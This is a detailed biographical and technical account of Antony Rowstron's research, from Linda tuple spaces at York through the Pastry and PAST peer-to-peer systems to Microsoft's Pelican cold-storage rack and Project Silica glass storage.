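# Antony Rowstron: from distributed systems research to Chief Technology Officer of ARIA

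## Early career: Linda and shared tuple spaces at York and Cambridge

Antony Rowstron, who also publishes as Ant Rowstron, is a British computer scientist and the first Chief Technology Officer of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research. He outlines his career on his web page. He received an MEng in computer systems and software engineering in 1993 and a DPhil in computer science in 1997, both from the University of York; his thesis is dated October 1996. In November 1996 he moved to the University of Cambridge. He worked at Microsoft Research in Cambridge from May 1999 to June 2025, for roughly the last five years as a Distinguished Engineer, and started at ARIA on 10 June 2025. He calls himself a systems researcher, working on storage, networking and distributed systems. His work in optics, physics and robotics came mostly in the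 last decade, although he led the UK robot football team for RoboCup 1998.

A distributed system is a set of computers that work together on one task over a network. Their programs have to pass data to each other, avoid duplicating work, and wait for results that are not ready yet. They cannot see each other's memory, and every message between them takes time. Rowstron's first research, at York and then at Cambridge, was about how such programs should coordinate.

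### Linda and the tuple space

The York work started from Linda, a coordination model that the American computer scientist David Gelernter developed in the mid-1980s. Linda programs do not send messages to each other. They put data into a shared store, the tuple space, and take it out again. A tuple is a short ordered record such as ("task", 7). Rowstron (1996), in *Bulk Primitives in Linda Run-Time Systems*, his thesis, describes the basic operations:

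- `out` puts a tuple into the tuple space.
- `in` takes a template, removes one tuple that matches it and returns that tuple to the program. If nothing matches, the program waits.
- `rd` works like `in` but returns a copy and leaves the tuple where it was.

Suppose one program performs `out("task", 7)`. A second performs `in("task", ?int)`, where `?int` stands for any integer. It receives ("task", 7) and removes the tuple from the space. If a third program then performs the same `in`, it waits until a program adds another task. The programs don't need each other's names or addresses, and the first may have finished before the second starts.

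When several tuples match a template, Linda may return any of them. This is harmless when a program is fetching a task, since any task will do, but it causes trouble when the program needs all the matches.

### The multiple rd problem

Rowstron and his supervisor, Alan Wood, ran into this problem while writing parallel image-processing programs, and named it the multiple rd problem in their 1996 paper *Solving the Linda multiple rd problem*. Suppose a tuple space holds people's names, and a program needs everyone called Rowstron. The template (?string, "Rowstron") matches all of them, but `rd` returns only one, and a second `rd` may return the same one. However often the program repeats the operation, it cannot be sure it has seen everyone. Using `in` instead prevents repeats, but it removes the names from the tuple space, so other programs reading the list can't see them.

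Their worked example is the composition of two binary relations. A binary relation is a set of ordered pairs, and composing R with S means joining each pair (a, b) in R to each pair (b, d) in S to make (a, d). Rowstron and Wood (1997), in *Solving the Linda multiple rd problem using the copy-collect primitive*, keep each relation in its own tuple space:

- R holds (1,3), (2,3), (3,7), (4,7) and (5,6).
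- S holds (3,7), (3,9), (5,8), (6,12) and (9,10).
- The composition is (1,7), (1,9), (2,7), (2,9) and (5,12).

This should be easy to run in parallel, with one worker process for each pair in R. But the workers that hold (1,3) and (2,3) both need the two pairs in S that begin with 3, and they need them at the same time.

Standard Linda offered two workarounds. In one, S contains a single lock tuple. A worker removes the lock, takes out the pairs it needs, uses them, puts them back and returns the lock. Only one worker can use S at a time, so the parallel program runs more or less sequentially, and a single process that ignores the lock breaks the scheme. In the other, the programmer numbers the tuples, so that (3,7) becomes (1,3,7), for example, and each worker reads them in order. The workers can do this at the same time, but each has to read all of S to find a few pairs, which doesn't use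 the matching that made Linda attractive.

Rowstron and Wood proposed a new operation, `copy-collect`, which copies every matching tuple from one tuple space to another and returns the number copied. The worker that holds (1,3) now proceeds like this:

1. It creates an empty tuple space that no other process can reach.
2. It performs `copy-collect` from S to that private space with the template (3, ?int). Copies of (3,7) and (3,9) arrive, the operation returns 2, and S has not changed.
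3. It performs `in` on the private space twice. Each `in` removes a tuple, so the same one cannot come up again, and nobody else misses it.
4. It puts (1,7) and (1,9) into the result space.

The worker with (2,3) does the same with its own private space, without waiting. Each worker uses the count to determine when to stop, because one `in` too many would leave it waiting forever.

The rules are deliberately loose when another process changes S during the copy. Two overlapping `copy-collect` operations each copy every matching tuple, but if an `in` removes a matching tuple during the copy, the copy may or may not include it. The thesis defends this looseness as natural, and also argues that strict all-at-once behaviour would require every machine that stores part of the tuple space to agree on the order of the bulk operations.

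In the 1996 test, R had five pairs and S had fifty, with four matches in S for each pair in R. The numbered version took 11,670 clock ticks, a plain sequential program 7,885, the lock version 7,143 and `copy-collect` 4,579. An expert Linda programmer had suggested that the approach was too fine-grained, and that S should be one big tuple for each worker to read whole. Rowstron and Wood disliked the idea because they wanted the tuple space itself to be the data structure, but they tried it and it took 7,244 ticks.

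Rowstron and Wood conceded that `copy-collect` can simply hide the lock inside the system. In their implementation, several processors each held part of the tuple space and locked only that part, which reduced the bottleneck but did not remove it. The bottleneck showed in their later measurements on a Meiko CS-1 parallel computer. With five workers, `copy-collect` was about twice as fast as the best of the older methods, but it fell short of the predicted fivefold gain over one worker because the underlying system was receiving more requests than it could handle.

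`copy-collect` built on `collect`, an operation Paul Butcher, Alan Wood and M. Atkins had already proposed, which moves matching tuples instead of copying them. According to the York Linda Team's *New Primitives*, the group first hoped that `collect` could replace both `inp` and `rdp`, the versions of `in` and `rd` that do not wait, whose meaning the group thought unsatisfactory. `collect` replaced only `inp`, and `copy-collect` replaced `rdp`. Andrew Douglas, another member, added the new operation to the York system, and the University of York's publication list names him as co-author, with Rowstron and Wood, of a 1996 report proposing it. Rowstron's thesis lists the study of the multiple rd problem and the case for `copy-collect` among his own contributions.

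### A run-time system that moves tuples in bulk

The other half of the thesis is about making these bulk primitives fast. The best Linda systems of the time were closed, which meant a compiler could examine all the programs together beforehand and work out where each kind of tuple should go. Rowstron wanted an open system. Programs can join and leave such a system at any time, so a compiler can't examine them all beforehand.

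His system, York Kernel II, classifies tuple spaces as local or remote while programs run. A tuple space is local to the process that created it until that process puts its handle (the reference programs use to reach it) into a remote tuple space or passes the handle to a process it started. All other tuple spaces are remote. A small library called the local tuple space manager keeps local spaces in the process's own memory, and shared servers hold the remote ones.

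This needs no global record of which processes can reach which tuple spaces. A second process can reach a tuple space only if the creator sends out its handle, which passes through the creator's own library. The library checks each outgoing tuple for handles, and if it finds one for a local space, it moves the whole space to the servers. Bulk primitives also trigger transfers. A `copy-collect` from a remote space to a local one suggests the process is about to use those tuples, so the servers send them together.

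In *An efficient distributed tuple space implementation for networks of heterogenous workstations*, Rowstron and Wood explain that moving tuples in bulk saves time because it takes fewer messages. Fetching N tuples one by one takes 2N messages, a request and a reply for each. Moving them as a group takes at most N + 1, and far fewer when the servers pack hundreds of tuples into one packet. Many of their tuples were under 50 bytes, while their network worked best with packets of about 30 kilobytes. Putting 1,000 tuples into a tuple space and taking them out again took 6.04 seconds with the local manager switched off and 0.035 seconds with it on. When the test forced the tuple space to be remote, the manager made no real difference.

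The same report claims speed-ups of 10 to 70 times over the best commercial system, which was C-Linda from Scientific Computing Associates. The claim rests on one program, the Hough transform, which finds straight lines in an image. Four Silicon Graphics Indy workstations on a 10-megabit Ethernet processed black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, with each pixel a tuple and one worker on each machine. The thesis gives these times in seconds:

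| Pixels set | C-Linda | York, local manager off | York, local manager on | York, sequential on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 523.20 | 670.48 | 56.32 | 68.70 |
| 75% | 523.37 | 559.03 | 42.61 | 53.31 |
| 50% | 510.92 | 447.14 | 26.39 | 37.88 |
| 25% | 514.47 | 337.91 | 15.19 | 22.67 |
| 0% | 520.59 | 182.15 | 7.46 | 5.18 |

The "70 times" figure comes from the bottom row, a blank image. C-Linda had no `copy-collect`, so its workers read all 65,536 pixels although none was set, while the York workers requested only set pixels and received none. The top row is the fairer test, as the thesis says, because both programs need every pixel there. York was 9.3 times faster in that row, which is still a large difference. The second column shows that this speedup came from the local manager, without which York was slower than C-Linda.

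In the last column, four workstations were only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as York's own sequential program on one machine, and were slower on the blank image. Rowstron attributed this to the algorithm, which involved too much communication and too little computation for a network of workstations. He also accepted that C-Linda would normally outperform his system on the many programs that don't need bulk primitives. Rowstron and Wood's conference paper on the work, *An Efficient Distributed Tuple Space Implementation for Networks of Workstations*, reasonably limits its claim to "certain classes of algorithms".

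York Kernel II was built for roughly thirty workstations on a local network. Rowstron's thesis ends with a design for a tree of servers that could cover a much wider area, but he had only a simple simulator of it.

### Bonita: asking early

Moving tuples closer helps only with tuples that the system can move in advance. For the rest, a program that performs `in` stops until the answer comes back, even when a matching tuple is sitting there. Rowstron and Wood, in *Bonita*, break the wait into its parts:

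$T_{pack} + T_{send} + T_{queue} + T_{process} + T_{block} + T_{reply} + T_{unpack}$

Only $T_{block}$ is time spent waiting for a tuple that does not exist yet. Profiling open Linda systems showed that most of the delay came from messages crossing the network and waiting for service.

The Bonita primitives separate making a request from receiving the answer. `dispatch` sends a request involving a single tuple and immediately returns an identifier, and `dispatch_bulk` does the same for `collect` and `copy-collect`. `arrived` checks locally whether the answer has come, and `obtain` collects it, waiting if necessary. A program can therefore ask for a tuple, carry on with a calculation and pick the tuple up afterwards. If the calculation lasts longer than the round trip, the program spends extra time only on packing, checking and unpacking.

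A program can also have several requests under way at once. Three `in` operations in a row take three round trips, whereas three dispatched requests take, at best, one round trip and two extra unpacking steps. Overlapping requests in this way gave speed-ups of 40% on a local network. Rowstron and Wood expected more over longer distances, where the round trip takes up more of the total time, but they had not measured that. Bonita had no way to cancel a request.

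### Cambridge, 1996 to 1999

At Cambridge, Rowstron was first a research associate in the Computer Laboratory and then a senior research associate in the Engineering Department. He also worked as a consultant for the Olivetti and Oracle Research Laboratory, which became AT&T Research Cambridge in 1998. He continued to work on Linda and shared tuple spaces, now over the internet.

Rowstron (1998) presented WCL, Bonita's successor, in the journal *World Wide Web*. He wrote bluntly that Bonita's primitives were complex and difficult because he and Wood had made each one do several jobs to keep their number down. WCL has more operations, each with one job. It separates the waiting and non-waiting forms, and adds a `cancel` operation and a `monitor` operation that streams matching tuples to a program as they appear.

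Rowstron then built a system to run WCL with Stuart Wray of the Computer Laboratory, funded by the Olivetti and Oracle laboratory. The system, described in *A Run-Time System for WCL*, keeps each tuple space whole on one server and moves it towards the programs that use it. If two programs in Britain share a tuple space stored in Germany, the system moves it to Britain, and the old server directs later requests to the new location. Rowstron and Wray tested this between Cambridge, York and Siegen. A program in Cambridge needed 112 seconds to retrieve 2,500 tuples from Siegen one at a time, but under 4 seconds when the tuple space moved first. This speedup of about 30 times was the best result; the smallest was 5.4 times. The tests ran early on a Sunday morning, when the network was quiet, with one program reading at a time. Sharing a tuple space between distant programs is harder because a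 move that helps one can slow another, and Rowstron and Wray saw some risk of a space moving back and forth repeatedly.

One central control program decided where to store each tuple space. They listed replacing it with a distributed version as future work.

Rowstron's last coordination paper before he joined Microsoft, *Mobile Co-ordination* (Rowstron, 1999), dealt with programs that fail halfway through a task. For example, a program might remove a tuple holding a shared counter in order to add one to it. If the program crashes before putting the tuple back, any other program that needs the counter waits forever. The usual remedy was a transaction, which hides a program's changes from other programs until the transaction ends. Rowstron argued that this can itself cause a deadlock. If a program inside a transaction puts out a tuple and waits for a reply, the other program cannot see the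 tuple until the transaction ends, so the reply never comes.

He proposed sending the few lines of code that remove and replace the counter to the server, which runs them only once it has received all of them, so the counter is not lost if the program crashes. The same mechanism allows an "agent will", a piece of code that the server keeps and runs if the program disappears, for instance to take a departed user's name off a chat list. All of this assumes that the server does not fail. The paper appeared at a conference in Amsterdam in late April 1999, and in May Rowstron joined Microsoft, where he was soon working on Pastry, a network with no central server.

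## Pastry and PAST: finding and storing data without a central server

Rowstron's Cambridge system for shared tuple spaces relied on one control program to decide where to store the data. At Microsoft he turned to networks without one. File-sharing services such as Napster and Gnutella had just made peer-to-peer systems popular. In these systems all the computers play the same role, and any can join or leave at any time, which makes it hard to find the computer that holds a particular item.

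Napster found files through a central database, so it wasn't purely peer-to-peer. Gnutella broadcast each query to other computers, which used a lot of bandwidth and limited how far it could grow. Neither Gnutella nor a third system, Freenet, could guarantee to find a file that existed. *Pastry* (Rowstron and Druschel, 2001) described a network that gives a definite answer in a small number of steps. Peter Druschel was at Rice University in Houston and did part of the work while visiting Microsoft in Cambridge. He and Rowstron are the only authors and do not separate their contributions.

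### Hashing and the distributed hash table

A hash function turns any input, such as a file name, into a fixed-length number. The same input always gives the same number, and different inputs give numbers that look random. Suppose 1,000 computers share out files by hashing each name, dividing the result by 1,000 and using the remainder to choose a computer. Anyone can then work out where a file is without an index. But if one computer leaves, everyone has to divide by 999 instead, and nearly every file is in the wrong place.

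A distributed hash table (DHT) spreads keys over many computers and finds the one responsible for a key without a central index. It gives the computers numbers from the same range as the keys, and each key belongs to the computer with the closest number. When a computer leaves, only its own keys have to be reassigned, whereas assigning keys by their remainder after division by the number of computers would move most of them. The DHT still needs a way to reach the closest computer when no machine has a full list of the others.

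### How Pastry routes a message

Pastry gives each computer, or node, a random 128-bit identifier, for instance by hashing its internet address. The identifiers form a circle, with the highest next to zero. Every message carries a key, and Pastry delivers the message to the live node whose identifier is numerically closest to that key.

For routing, Pastry treats identifiers and keys as strings of digits, each *b* bits long. Usually *b* is 4, which gives hexadecimal digits (0 to 9, then A to F). Each node stores the addresses of a small selection of other nodes, mainly in two lists:

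- The routing table has a row for each number of leading digits that another node can share with this one. Row 0 lists nodes with a different first digit, one for each of the 15 alternatives. Row 1 lists nodes with the same first digit and a different second digit, and so on.
- The leaf set lists the nodes with the nearest identifiers, half of them higher and half lower. It typically has 16 or 32 members.

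When a message arrives, the node checks whether the key falls within the range of its leaf set. If it does, the node sends the message to the member numerically closest to the key. Otherwise, it uses its routing table to find a node that shares at least one more leading digit with the key than it does. Occasionally the table entry it needs is empty, and it sends the message to a node that shares just as many digits but is numerically closer to the key. Each step either matches more leading digits or moves the message numerically closer to the key, so the message can't loop.

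Suppose a network has about 5,000 nodes and short identifiers of four hexadecimal digits. Node 2E91 sends a message with the key 7C3F:

| Message is at | Leading digits shared with 7C3F | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| 2E91 | none | 7A05, from row 0 of the routing table |
| 7A05 | 7 | 7CE8, from row 1 |
| 7CE8 | 7C | 7C38, from row 2 |
| 7C38 | 7C3 | 7C41, from the leaf set |
| 7C41 | 7C | none: the message has arrived |

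The last hop goes to 7C41 because it is only 2 away from the key, while 7C38 is 7 away, even though 7C38 shares more digits with the key. The routing table quickly gets a message close to the key, and the leaf set then directs it to the right node.

Each hop through the routing table matches another digit and so divides the number of candidate nodes by $2^b$. With N nodes, the expected number of hops is

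$\lceil \log_{2^b} N \rceil$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a million nodes and *b* = 4, the logarithm of 1,000,000 to base 16 is about 4.98, which gives 5 hops. The candidates fall from a million to 62,500, then to roughly 3,900, 244, 15 and 1. The routing table needs only about 75 entries, five rows of 15. Setting *b* to 1 would cut that to about 20 entries, but messages would then need about 20 hops.

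### Joining and failing

A new node needs the address of one existing node, preferably a nearby one. Through that node it sends a join message with its own identifier as the key. Pastry routes the message as usual to the node with the closest identifier, and the new node bases its leaf set on that node's. It builds its routing table from the tables of the nodes along the route. It takes row 0 from the first node, because row 0 suits any identifier. The second node's identifier usually has the same first digit as the new node's, so the new node takes row 1 from it, and so on down the table. The new node then sends its tables to every node listed in them. By Rowstron and Druschel's formula, joining a network of a million nodes would take roughly 240 messages.

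Nodes can also disappear without warning. If a member of a node's leaf set stops responding, the node contacts the furthest live member on the same side and fills the gap from that member's leaf set. It repairs a routing-table entry only when it tries to use the entry and gets no reply. With a leaf set of 16, Pastry guarantees eventual delivery unless eight nodes with adjacent identifiers fail at the same time. Because identifiers are random, those eight nodes are probably in different places and have different owners, so one power cut is unlikely to disable all eight.

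A split in the underlying internet is harder to handle. The nodes on each side may form separate Pastry networks, which can stay separate after the connection returns because nodes find each other almost entirely through Pastry itself. Rowstron and Druschel suggested that nodes occasionally search their local network for unknown nodes.

### What the simulations found

Rowstron and Druschel tested their prototype with 1,000 to 100,000 nodes, all running on one four-processor machine over an emulated network. At each size, they sent 200,000 messages between random pairs of nodes. With 100,000 nodes, 64% of messages took four hops and none took more than five, which is what the formula predicts.

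A route with few hops can still be long if each hop crosses an ocean. Pastry therefore fills each routing-table entry with a nearby node where it has a choice. The choice is wide in row 0, where a sixteenth of all nodes would do for any one entry, and it narrows by a factor of 16 with each row. Early hops therefore tend to be short and later ones long. In the simulations, messages travelled only about 30% to 40% further than they would have done directly, although each node had about 75 routing-table entries instead of 99,999. (The PAST paper puts the extra distance at 50% and cites the Pastry paper for it, without explaining the difference.)

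These distances came from nodes placed at random on a flat square. Real internet hosts cluster, and the direct path between two of them isn't always the fastest. Rowstron and Druschel said early results from a more realistic model showed no significant change.

They also made 500 of 5,000 nodes fail at once. The average route lengthened from 2.73 hops to 2.96 with repairs switched off, and fell to 2.74 once the nodes had repaired their tables. The repairs took 57 remote calls per failed node.

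### PAST: storing files on top of Pastry

Pastry finds a node but doesn't store anything. Rowstron and Druschel, who also created Pastry, built PAST on top of it to store files permanently across many people's machines. *Storage management and caching in PAST* describes the system as intended for archives and for distributing content. A file can't change after its owner inserts it. PAST has no search, so a user must already have a file's identifier to retrieve it.

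PAST makes that identifier by hashing the file's name, the owner's public key and a random number called a salt. It then stores copies on the *k* nodes whose identifiers are closest. A lookup uses the file's identifier as a Pastry key and stops at the first node that has a copy. In a simulation with 10,000 nodes and *k* = 5, Pastry reached the copy nearest the user 76% of the time, and one of the two nearest 92% of the time. If a node fails, the next closest node makes a new copy. PAST also caches extra copies of popular files in spare disk space, and can discard these copies when it needs the space.

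Hashing gives each node roughly the same number of files, but files vary enormously in size and so do disks. Some nodes fill up while others are half empty. PAST deals with this in two ways:

- **Replica diversion** moves one copy. If a node responsible for a file has too little room, it passes its copy to the member of its leaf set with the most free space (among those not already involved) and keeps a pointer. Another node keeps a second pointer, so the copy is still reachable if the first node fails.
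- **File diversion** moves every copy. If diverting a copy doesn't work either, PAST hashes the file again with a new salt. The new identifier belongs to a different part of the circle, where there may be more room. PAST gives up after four attempts.

A PAST node rejects a file that would use more than a set fraction of its remaining space. In the main tests, the fraction was 10% for a node's own copies and 5% for copies diverted from other nodes. A node with 20 megabytes left would therefore accept a file of up to 2 megabytes in the first case and 1 megabyte in the second. As disks fill up, PAST rejects large files first.

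The main test used logs of web traffic, with 1.86 million files totalling 18.7 gigabytes. PAST tried to store five copies of each file on 2,250 nodes. With both kinds of diversion switched off, 51.1% of inserts failed and the disks were only 60.8% full. With diversion on and a leaf set of 32, PAST rejected 0.7% of inserts and the disks were 98.2% full. With a leaf set of 16, it rejected 2.4% and the disks were 94.9% full. Raising the 10% limit to 50% filled the disks to 99.7%, but PAST then rejected 12% of the files, because the large files it now accepted took up space that could have held many small ones.

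The 0.7% rejection rate understates how much data PAST turned away, because it counts files and not bytes. Five copies of everything would have needed about 93 gigabytes, and the nodes had only 61. When they were 98.2% full, they held five copies of about 12 gigabytes, so the few rejected files must have contained roughly a third of the data. PAST had to reject something in this test, and rejecting a few big files was sensible, though it would have suited a video archive less well. The disks averaged only 27 megabytes because the available logs were too small to fill realistic ones. Rowstron and Druschel argued that the small disks made the task harder, and they got similar results with a second set of files from their own institutions.

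### When nodes come and go quickly

In the Pastry failure test, 500 nodes disappeared once and the network then had time to recover. Real file-sharing networks had no such pause because people constantly joined and left, which Rhea, Geels and colleagues (2004) call churn. Their paper, *Handling Churn in a DHT*, collected measurements of how long people stayed connected, and the medians ranged from a minute to an hour.

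In one experiment, 1,000 nodes of FreePastry 1.3, Rice University's version of Pastry, ran over an emulated network with limited bandwidth and lost packets. Under heavy churn, when nodes joined and left rapidly, most lookups never finished. FreePastry generally recovered when the churn stopped. The most likely explanation was that nodes waited too long for replies from nodes that had already left, then left the network themselves with requests still queued.

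Rhea and colleagues also suspected that the way FreePastry repaired its leaf sets could worsen congestion. If a node's internet link is congested and a neighbour's reply arrives late, the node wrongly concludes that the neighbour has failed and immediately sends its revised leaf set to all the others. These messages add to the congestion and delay more replies, so the node concludes that more neighbours have failed. In their own system, Bamboo, nodes exchange leaf sets at regular intervals whether or not anything has failed, and use each neighbour's past response times to decide how long to wait for its reply. Bamboo coped with much higher churn than FreePastry.

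This is a serious criticism of FreePastry, but less so of Pastry's design. Bamboo uses the same routing method and the same arrangement of neighbours, which Rhea and colleagues chose because it keeps working well when links fail. MIT's version of Chord, a rival DHT, also had trouble in their tests. Almost all its lookups finished, but they became much slower as churn increased.

Rowstron was already working on the problem. In *Performance and Dependability of structured peer-to-peer overlays*, Castro, Costa and Rowstron (2004) started from the same evidence of high churn and the same doubts about whether these networks were dependable. They used MSPastry, Microsoft's own version of Pastry. Both groups had issued technical reports in 2003, so this work was not a reply to Bamboo. Rhea and colleagues describe MSPastry's repairs as more complex than FreePastry's but using less bandwidth. They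 were concerned that the Microsoft group had relied on simulations, which can cover far larger networks but usually leave out queues and lost packets, and so can miss the feedback loop. They raised a similar concern about an earlier paper by Mahajan, Castro and Rowstron, which proposed increasing maintenance traffic automatically as failures rose. But they didn't test MSPastry themselves, so their results don't show whether it would have had the same problem.

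### Malicious nodes

Pastry can route around a crashed node because the node doesn't reply, but a malicious node can accept a message and then drop it. In a network of a million nodes, a five-hop route passes through four other nodes before it reaches its destination. If one node in ten is malicious, the chance that all four are honest is $0.9^4$, or about 66%, so around a third of messages encounter at least one malicious node. Resending a message doesn't help if it takes the same route.

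Rowstron and Druschel proposed choosing at random among the acceptable next hops, so that a message sent repeatedly would eventually take a route that avoided bad nodes. PAST added smartcards, which prevented an attacker from choosing identifiers next to a target, and signed certificates, which let users check that a file was genuine. PAST could find files without a central server, but the cards needed an issuer whom everyone trusted, so in this form it still depended on a central authority to decide who could join.

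A year later, Rowstron, Druschel and three co-authors took up secure routing as a problem in its own right, evidently not satisfied with the earlier precautions. In *Secure Routing for Structured Peer-to-Peer Overlay Networks* (Castro, Druschel and colleagues, 2002), they wrote that overlays like these could survive the crash of a large fraction of their nodes but were not secure, and that even a small fraction of malicious nodes could prevent correct delivery throughout the network.

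### Who invented the DHT?

Several groups came up with the idea at almost the same time. Tapestry, from Berkeley, appeared as a technical report in April 2001. Chord and CAN (the Content-Addressable Network) followed in August, both at the same conference. The Pastry paper came out in November, although Druschel and Rowstron had presented an early version of PAST in May.

Pastry and Tapestry are the most alike, since both route messages by matching successive digits of the destination's identifier. Plaxton, Rajaraman and Richa had already used this approach in the 1990s, but their scheme could not reorganise itself as nodes came and went. Chord routes messages by the numerical distance left to the destination, and in 2001 it had no explicit mechanism for preferring nearby nodes. CAN places nodes in a space of *d* dimensions. Its routing tables stay the same size as the network grows, but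 the number of hops in a network of *N* nodes is proportional to $dN^{1/d}$, which grows faster than Pastry's logarithmic hop count.

Rowstron describes Pastry as "one of the original DHTs". He makes a bolder claim for PAST, calling it the first highly distributed key-value store. That claim is debatable, because OceanStore's designers had described a global-scale store in 2000, and CFS, a file store built on Chord, appeared at the same conference as the full PAST paper.

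Pastry supported much other research. The PAST page at FreePastry (2001), which Rowstron maintained, lists applications including Scribe for group communication, Squirrel for shared web caching and SplitStream for distributing large files.

Pastry's influence on commercial products is harder to establish. On its page about his fellowship, *Dr Antony Rowstron FREng*, the Royal Academy of Engineering credits Rowstron as one of the original inventors of DHTs and says this work affected the original Skype, Microsoft Windows and Service Fabric, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. It does not identify the components affected or explain whether the engineers used code, a published design or just the general idea. A direct connection to Windows and Service Fabric is plausible because Rowstron worked for Microsoft. Skype did not belong to Microsoft until 2011, and its founders could have learned about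 DHTs from any of the groups developing them. The Academy also refers only to DHTs in general, so it could be right about all three products even if none of them used Pastry. At least one large file-sharing network, Overnet, used a different DHT called Kademlia.

Pastry won a ten-year test-of-time award in 2011. Besides his Academy fellowship, Rowstron has received the Mark Weiser Award from SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, and the Lifetime Achievement Award from EuroSys, the European chapter of SIGOPS.

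### CamCube: the same idea inside a data centre

Two nodes with neighbouring Pastry identifiers may be on different continents. In a data centre, one organisation owns the machines and decides how to cable them, so it can make neighbours in the key space physical neighbours too. Rowstron and colleagues at Microsoft Research tried this in the CamCube project.

CamCube connects each server directly to six others in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces join up. A server's position in the grid is also its address in the key space, which makes the scheme closer to CAN than to Pastry. Each hop towards a key follows one cable, and software on the servers can decide how to route its own traffic. In an 8 by 8 by 8 grid of 512 servers, no two are more than 12 hops apart. The servers have to forward each other's messages, which switches do in an ordinary data centre.

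## Data-centre storage at Microsoft: Pelican and Project Silica

CamCube rearranged the cables between a data centre's servers. Rowstron also worked for many years on the servers' storage, particularly for cold data, which people rarely read but have to keep.

Engineers usually design data-centre hardware to handle peak load. A normal storage rack has enough power and cooling for every disk to run at once, and the disks keep spinning so that they can respond in milliseconds. Cold data rarely needs this capacity or speed, so its owner pays for fans, power supplies and network capacity that mostly sit unused, and for the electricity to keep the disks spinning.

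### Write off-loading

One remedy is to stop idle disks. In 2008 most people thought this wouldn't work for servers because the idle periods were too short. To check this for *Write Off-Loading* (2008), Narayanan, Donnelly and Rowstron recorded every read and write for a week on 13 servers in their own building. The servers had 179 disks, grouped into 36 volumes (a volume is one or more disks that act as a single drive).

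The average volume was busy 60% of the time, but would have been busy only 21% of the time without the writes. Reads were more common overall but tended to come in bursts, while a trickle of writes kept many of the disks spinning.

Write off-loading sends those writes to other volumes. Each volume has a manager, a program that stops the disks after they have been idle for a while. If a server then writes to the volume, the manager stores the data in spare space on another volume that is still running, and records where the latest version is. It restarts the stopped disks when a server needs to read data that is only on them, or when too much diverted data has built up. Later, when the disks are idle, it copies the diverted data back.

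Narayanan and colleagues replayed parts of the recordings on a test rack. Stopping idle disks alone saved 28–36% of the energy, and write off-loading increased the saving to 45–60%. All the writes and 99% of the reads were as fast as before. But this saved only electricity, because all the disks could still run at once and the data centre still had to pay for enough power and cooling equipment to support them.

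### Pelican: a rack that can't run all its disks

Pelican's designers left out most of that equipment. *Pelican* (Balakrishnan, Black and colleagues, 2014) describes a prototype rack with 1,152 disks, which hold over 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes). The rack has enough cooling for 96 disks, about 8%, to spin at once, and enough power for 144. About 50 disks can fill its 40-gigabit network connection, so the rest of the 96 can be starting up for the next requests.

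The software has to choose which disks to run, because each group of 12 shares a channel of cooling air that can cool only one spinning disk, and each tray of 16 has enough power to spin only two. Starting too many disks in a tray trips an electronic fuse that cuts the power to all 16, and starting too many in an air channel makes them overheat and wear out sooner.

Every file also needs 18 disks at the same time. Pelican cuts the file into pieces and calculates three spare pieces for every 15, then puts the 18 on different disks. Any 15 are enough to recover the data, so three disks can fail without any data being lost. If the software picked 18 compatible disks at random for each file, two files would usually have some disks that couldn't run together, and the rack would have to read one file after the other. In simulations, random placement never delivered more than 0.7 gigabits a second.

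Pelican avoids this by dividing the disks into 48 fixed groups of 24. All the disks in a group can spin together, and each file stays within one group. The groups are in four classes of 12. Groups in the same class draw on the same cooling and power, so only one can run at a time, but groups in different classes never conflict. Pelican can therefore run one group from each class at once, or 96 disks.

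Starting a group takes at least 8 seconds. If a class handled requests in the order they arrived, about 11 out of 12 would need a different group from the one before, and it would manage at best about eight requests a minute. The scheduler therefore lets a request move ahead in the queue to join others for the same group, but limits how far it can delay the requests it overtakes. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested different limits at five requests a second, each for a 1-gigabyte file. Raising the limit from 50 gigabytes of reordering to 350 nearly doubled throughput. Raising it above 350 added little throughput, and the slowest requests took longer.

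They then used a simulator, which they had checked against the real Pelican, to compare Pelican with a fully provisioned rack, in which all 1,152 disks could spin at once. Up to four requests a second, the two racks had almost the same throughput. At five, the most the network connection could carry, Pelican rejected 35% of requests and the full rack about 1%. With no network limit, the full rack reached 106 gigabits a second, while Pelican had few disks left to use the extra capacity.

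The main drawback was delay. Even when Pelican was otherwise idle, the first byte of a file took 14.2 seconds on average to arrive, compared with tens of milliseconds from the full rack. Pelican's disks used an average of 2.6 to 3.3 kilowatts, depending on the load, and 3.7 at most, compared with nearly 11 if all of them had been spinning. The power saving seems worth the delay for files that people open once a year.

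Balakrishnan and colleagues were less sure how long the disks would last. Companies had avoided stopping and starting disks because it tends to make more of them fail. Pelican starts all 24 disks in a group together, so they might also fail together. The design was also brittle, because any change to the cooling or power meant reworking the layout and the scheduler.

On an older home page at Microsoft Research, Rowstron wrote that Pelican "moved to Azure", but did not say how widely Azure used it. He also linked a 2013 project, IOFlow, to a Windows Server feature that limits storage traffic. On the earlier question of Pastry's influence on Windows, he wrote there that Pastry contributed directly to two Windows programming interfaces, and that one of them even has a leaf set.

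### Optics for the Cloud

Rowstron had led a small systems team since about 2010. Around 2015 he refocused it on optical technologies for storage, networking and computing, under the name Optics for the Cloud. It now needed people who understood materials and devices as well as software. By Rowstron's account, the team grew to around 70 people, with about five major projects at a time, and ran out of meeting rooms to turn into laboratories. Microsoft opened a second Cambridge research building, with three floors of labs, in September 2022. Rowstron's Microsoft Research profile also lists him as deputy director of the Cambridge lab.

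The team's best-known project was Silica, which stores data in glass. The technique came from the University of Southampton, where the physicist Peter Kazansky and his colleagues published work on long-lasting glass storage in 2014. Dumé (2026), in *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years*, credits Rowstron with recognising the technique's potential and so starting Microsoft's work on it. Kazansky co-authored the project's 2018 paper. His group also continued its own research and, according to the scientific publisher Optica, could write about 230 kilobytes a second by 2021.

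Rowstron's contribution to Silica's later results is harder to identify. Richard Black was the project's research director, and Stefanovici (2024), in *Project Silica*, put the effort at more than 160 person-years. The main systems paper lists its 57 authors alphabetically.

### Why use glass?

Hard disks last about five years, and tapes, the usual choice for archives, last about ten. Their owners have to keep checking the data for errors and copying it to new disks or tapes. In *Project Silica*, Anderson, Aranas and colleagues (2023) argue that for most archives this upkeep costs more than serving the customers. Data stored in glass should not need to be checked or copied.

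They also studied six months of traffic at a large cloud provider's tape libraries. Customers wrote 47 megabytes for every one they read. Files of about 4 megabytes or less accounted for 59% of the reads but only 1.2% of the data read. Tape handles small reads badly because a modern tape is over a kilometre long and takes more than a minute to wind. The team therefore concentrated more on getting to a file quickly than on reading it quickly.

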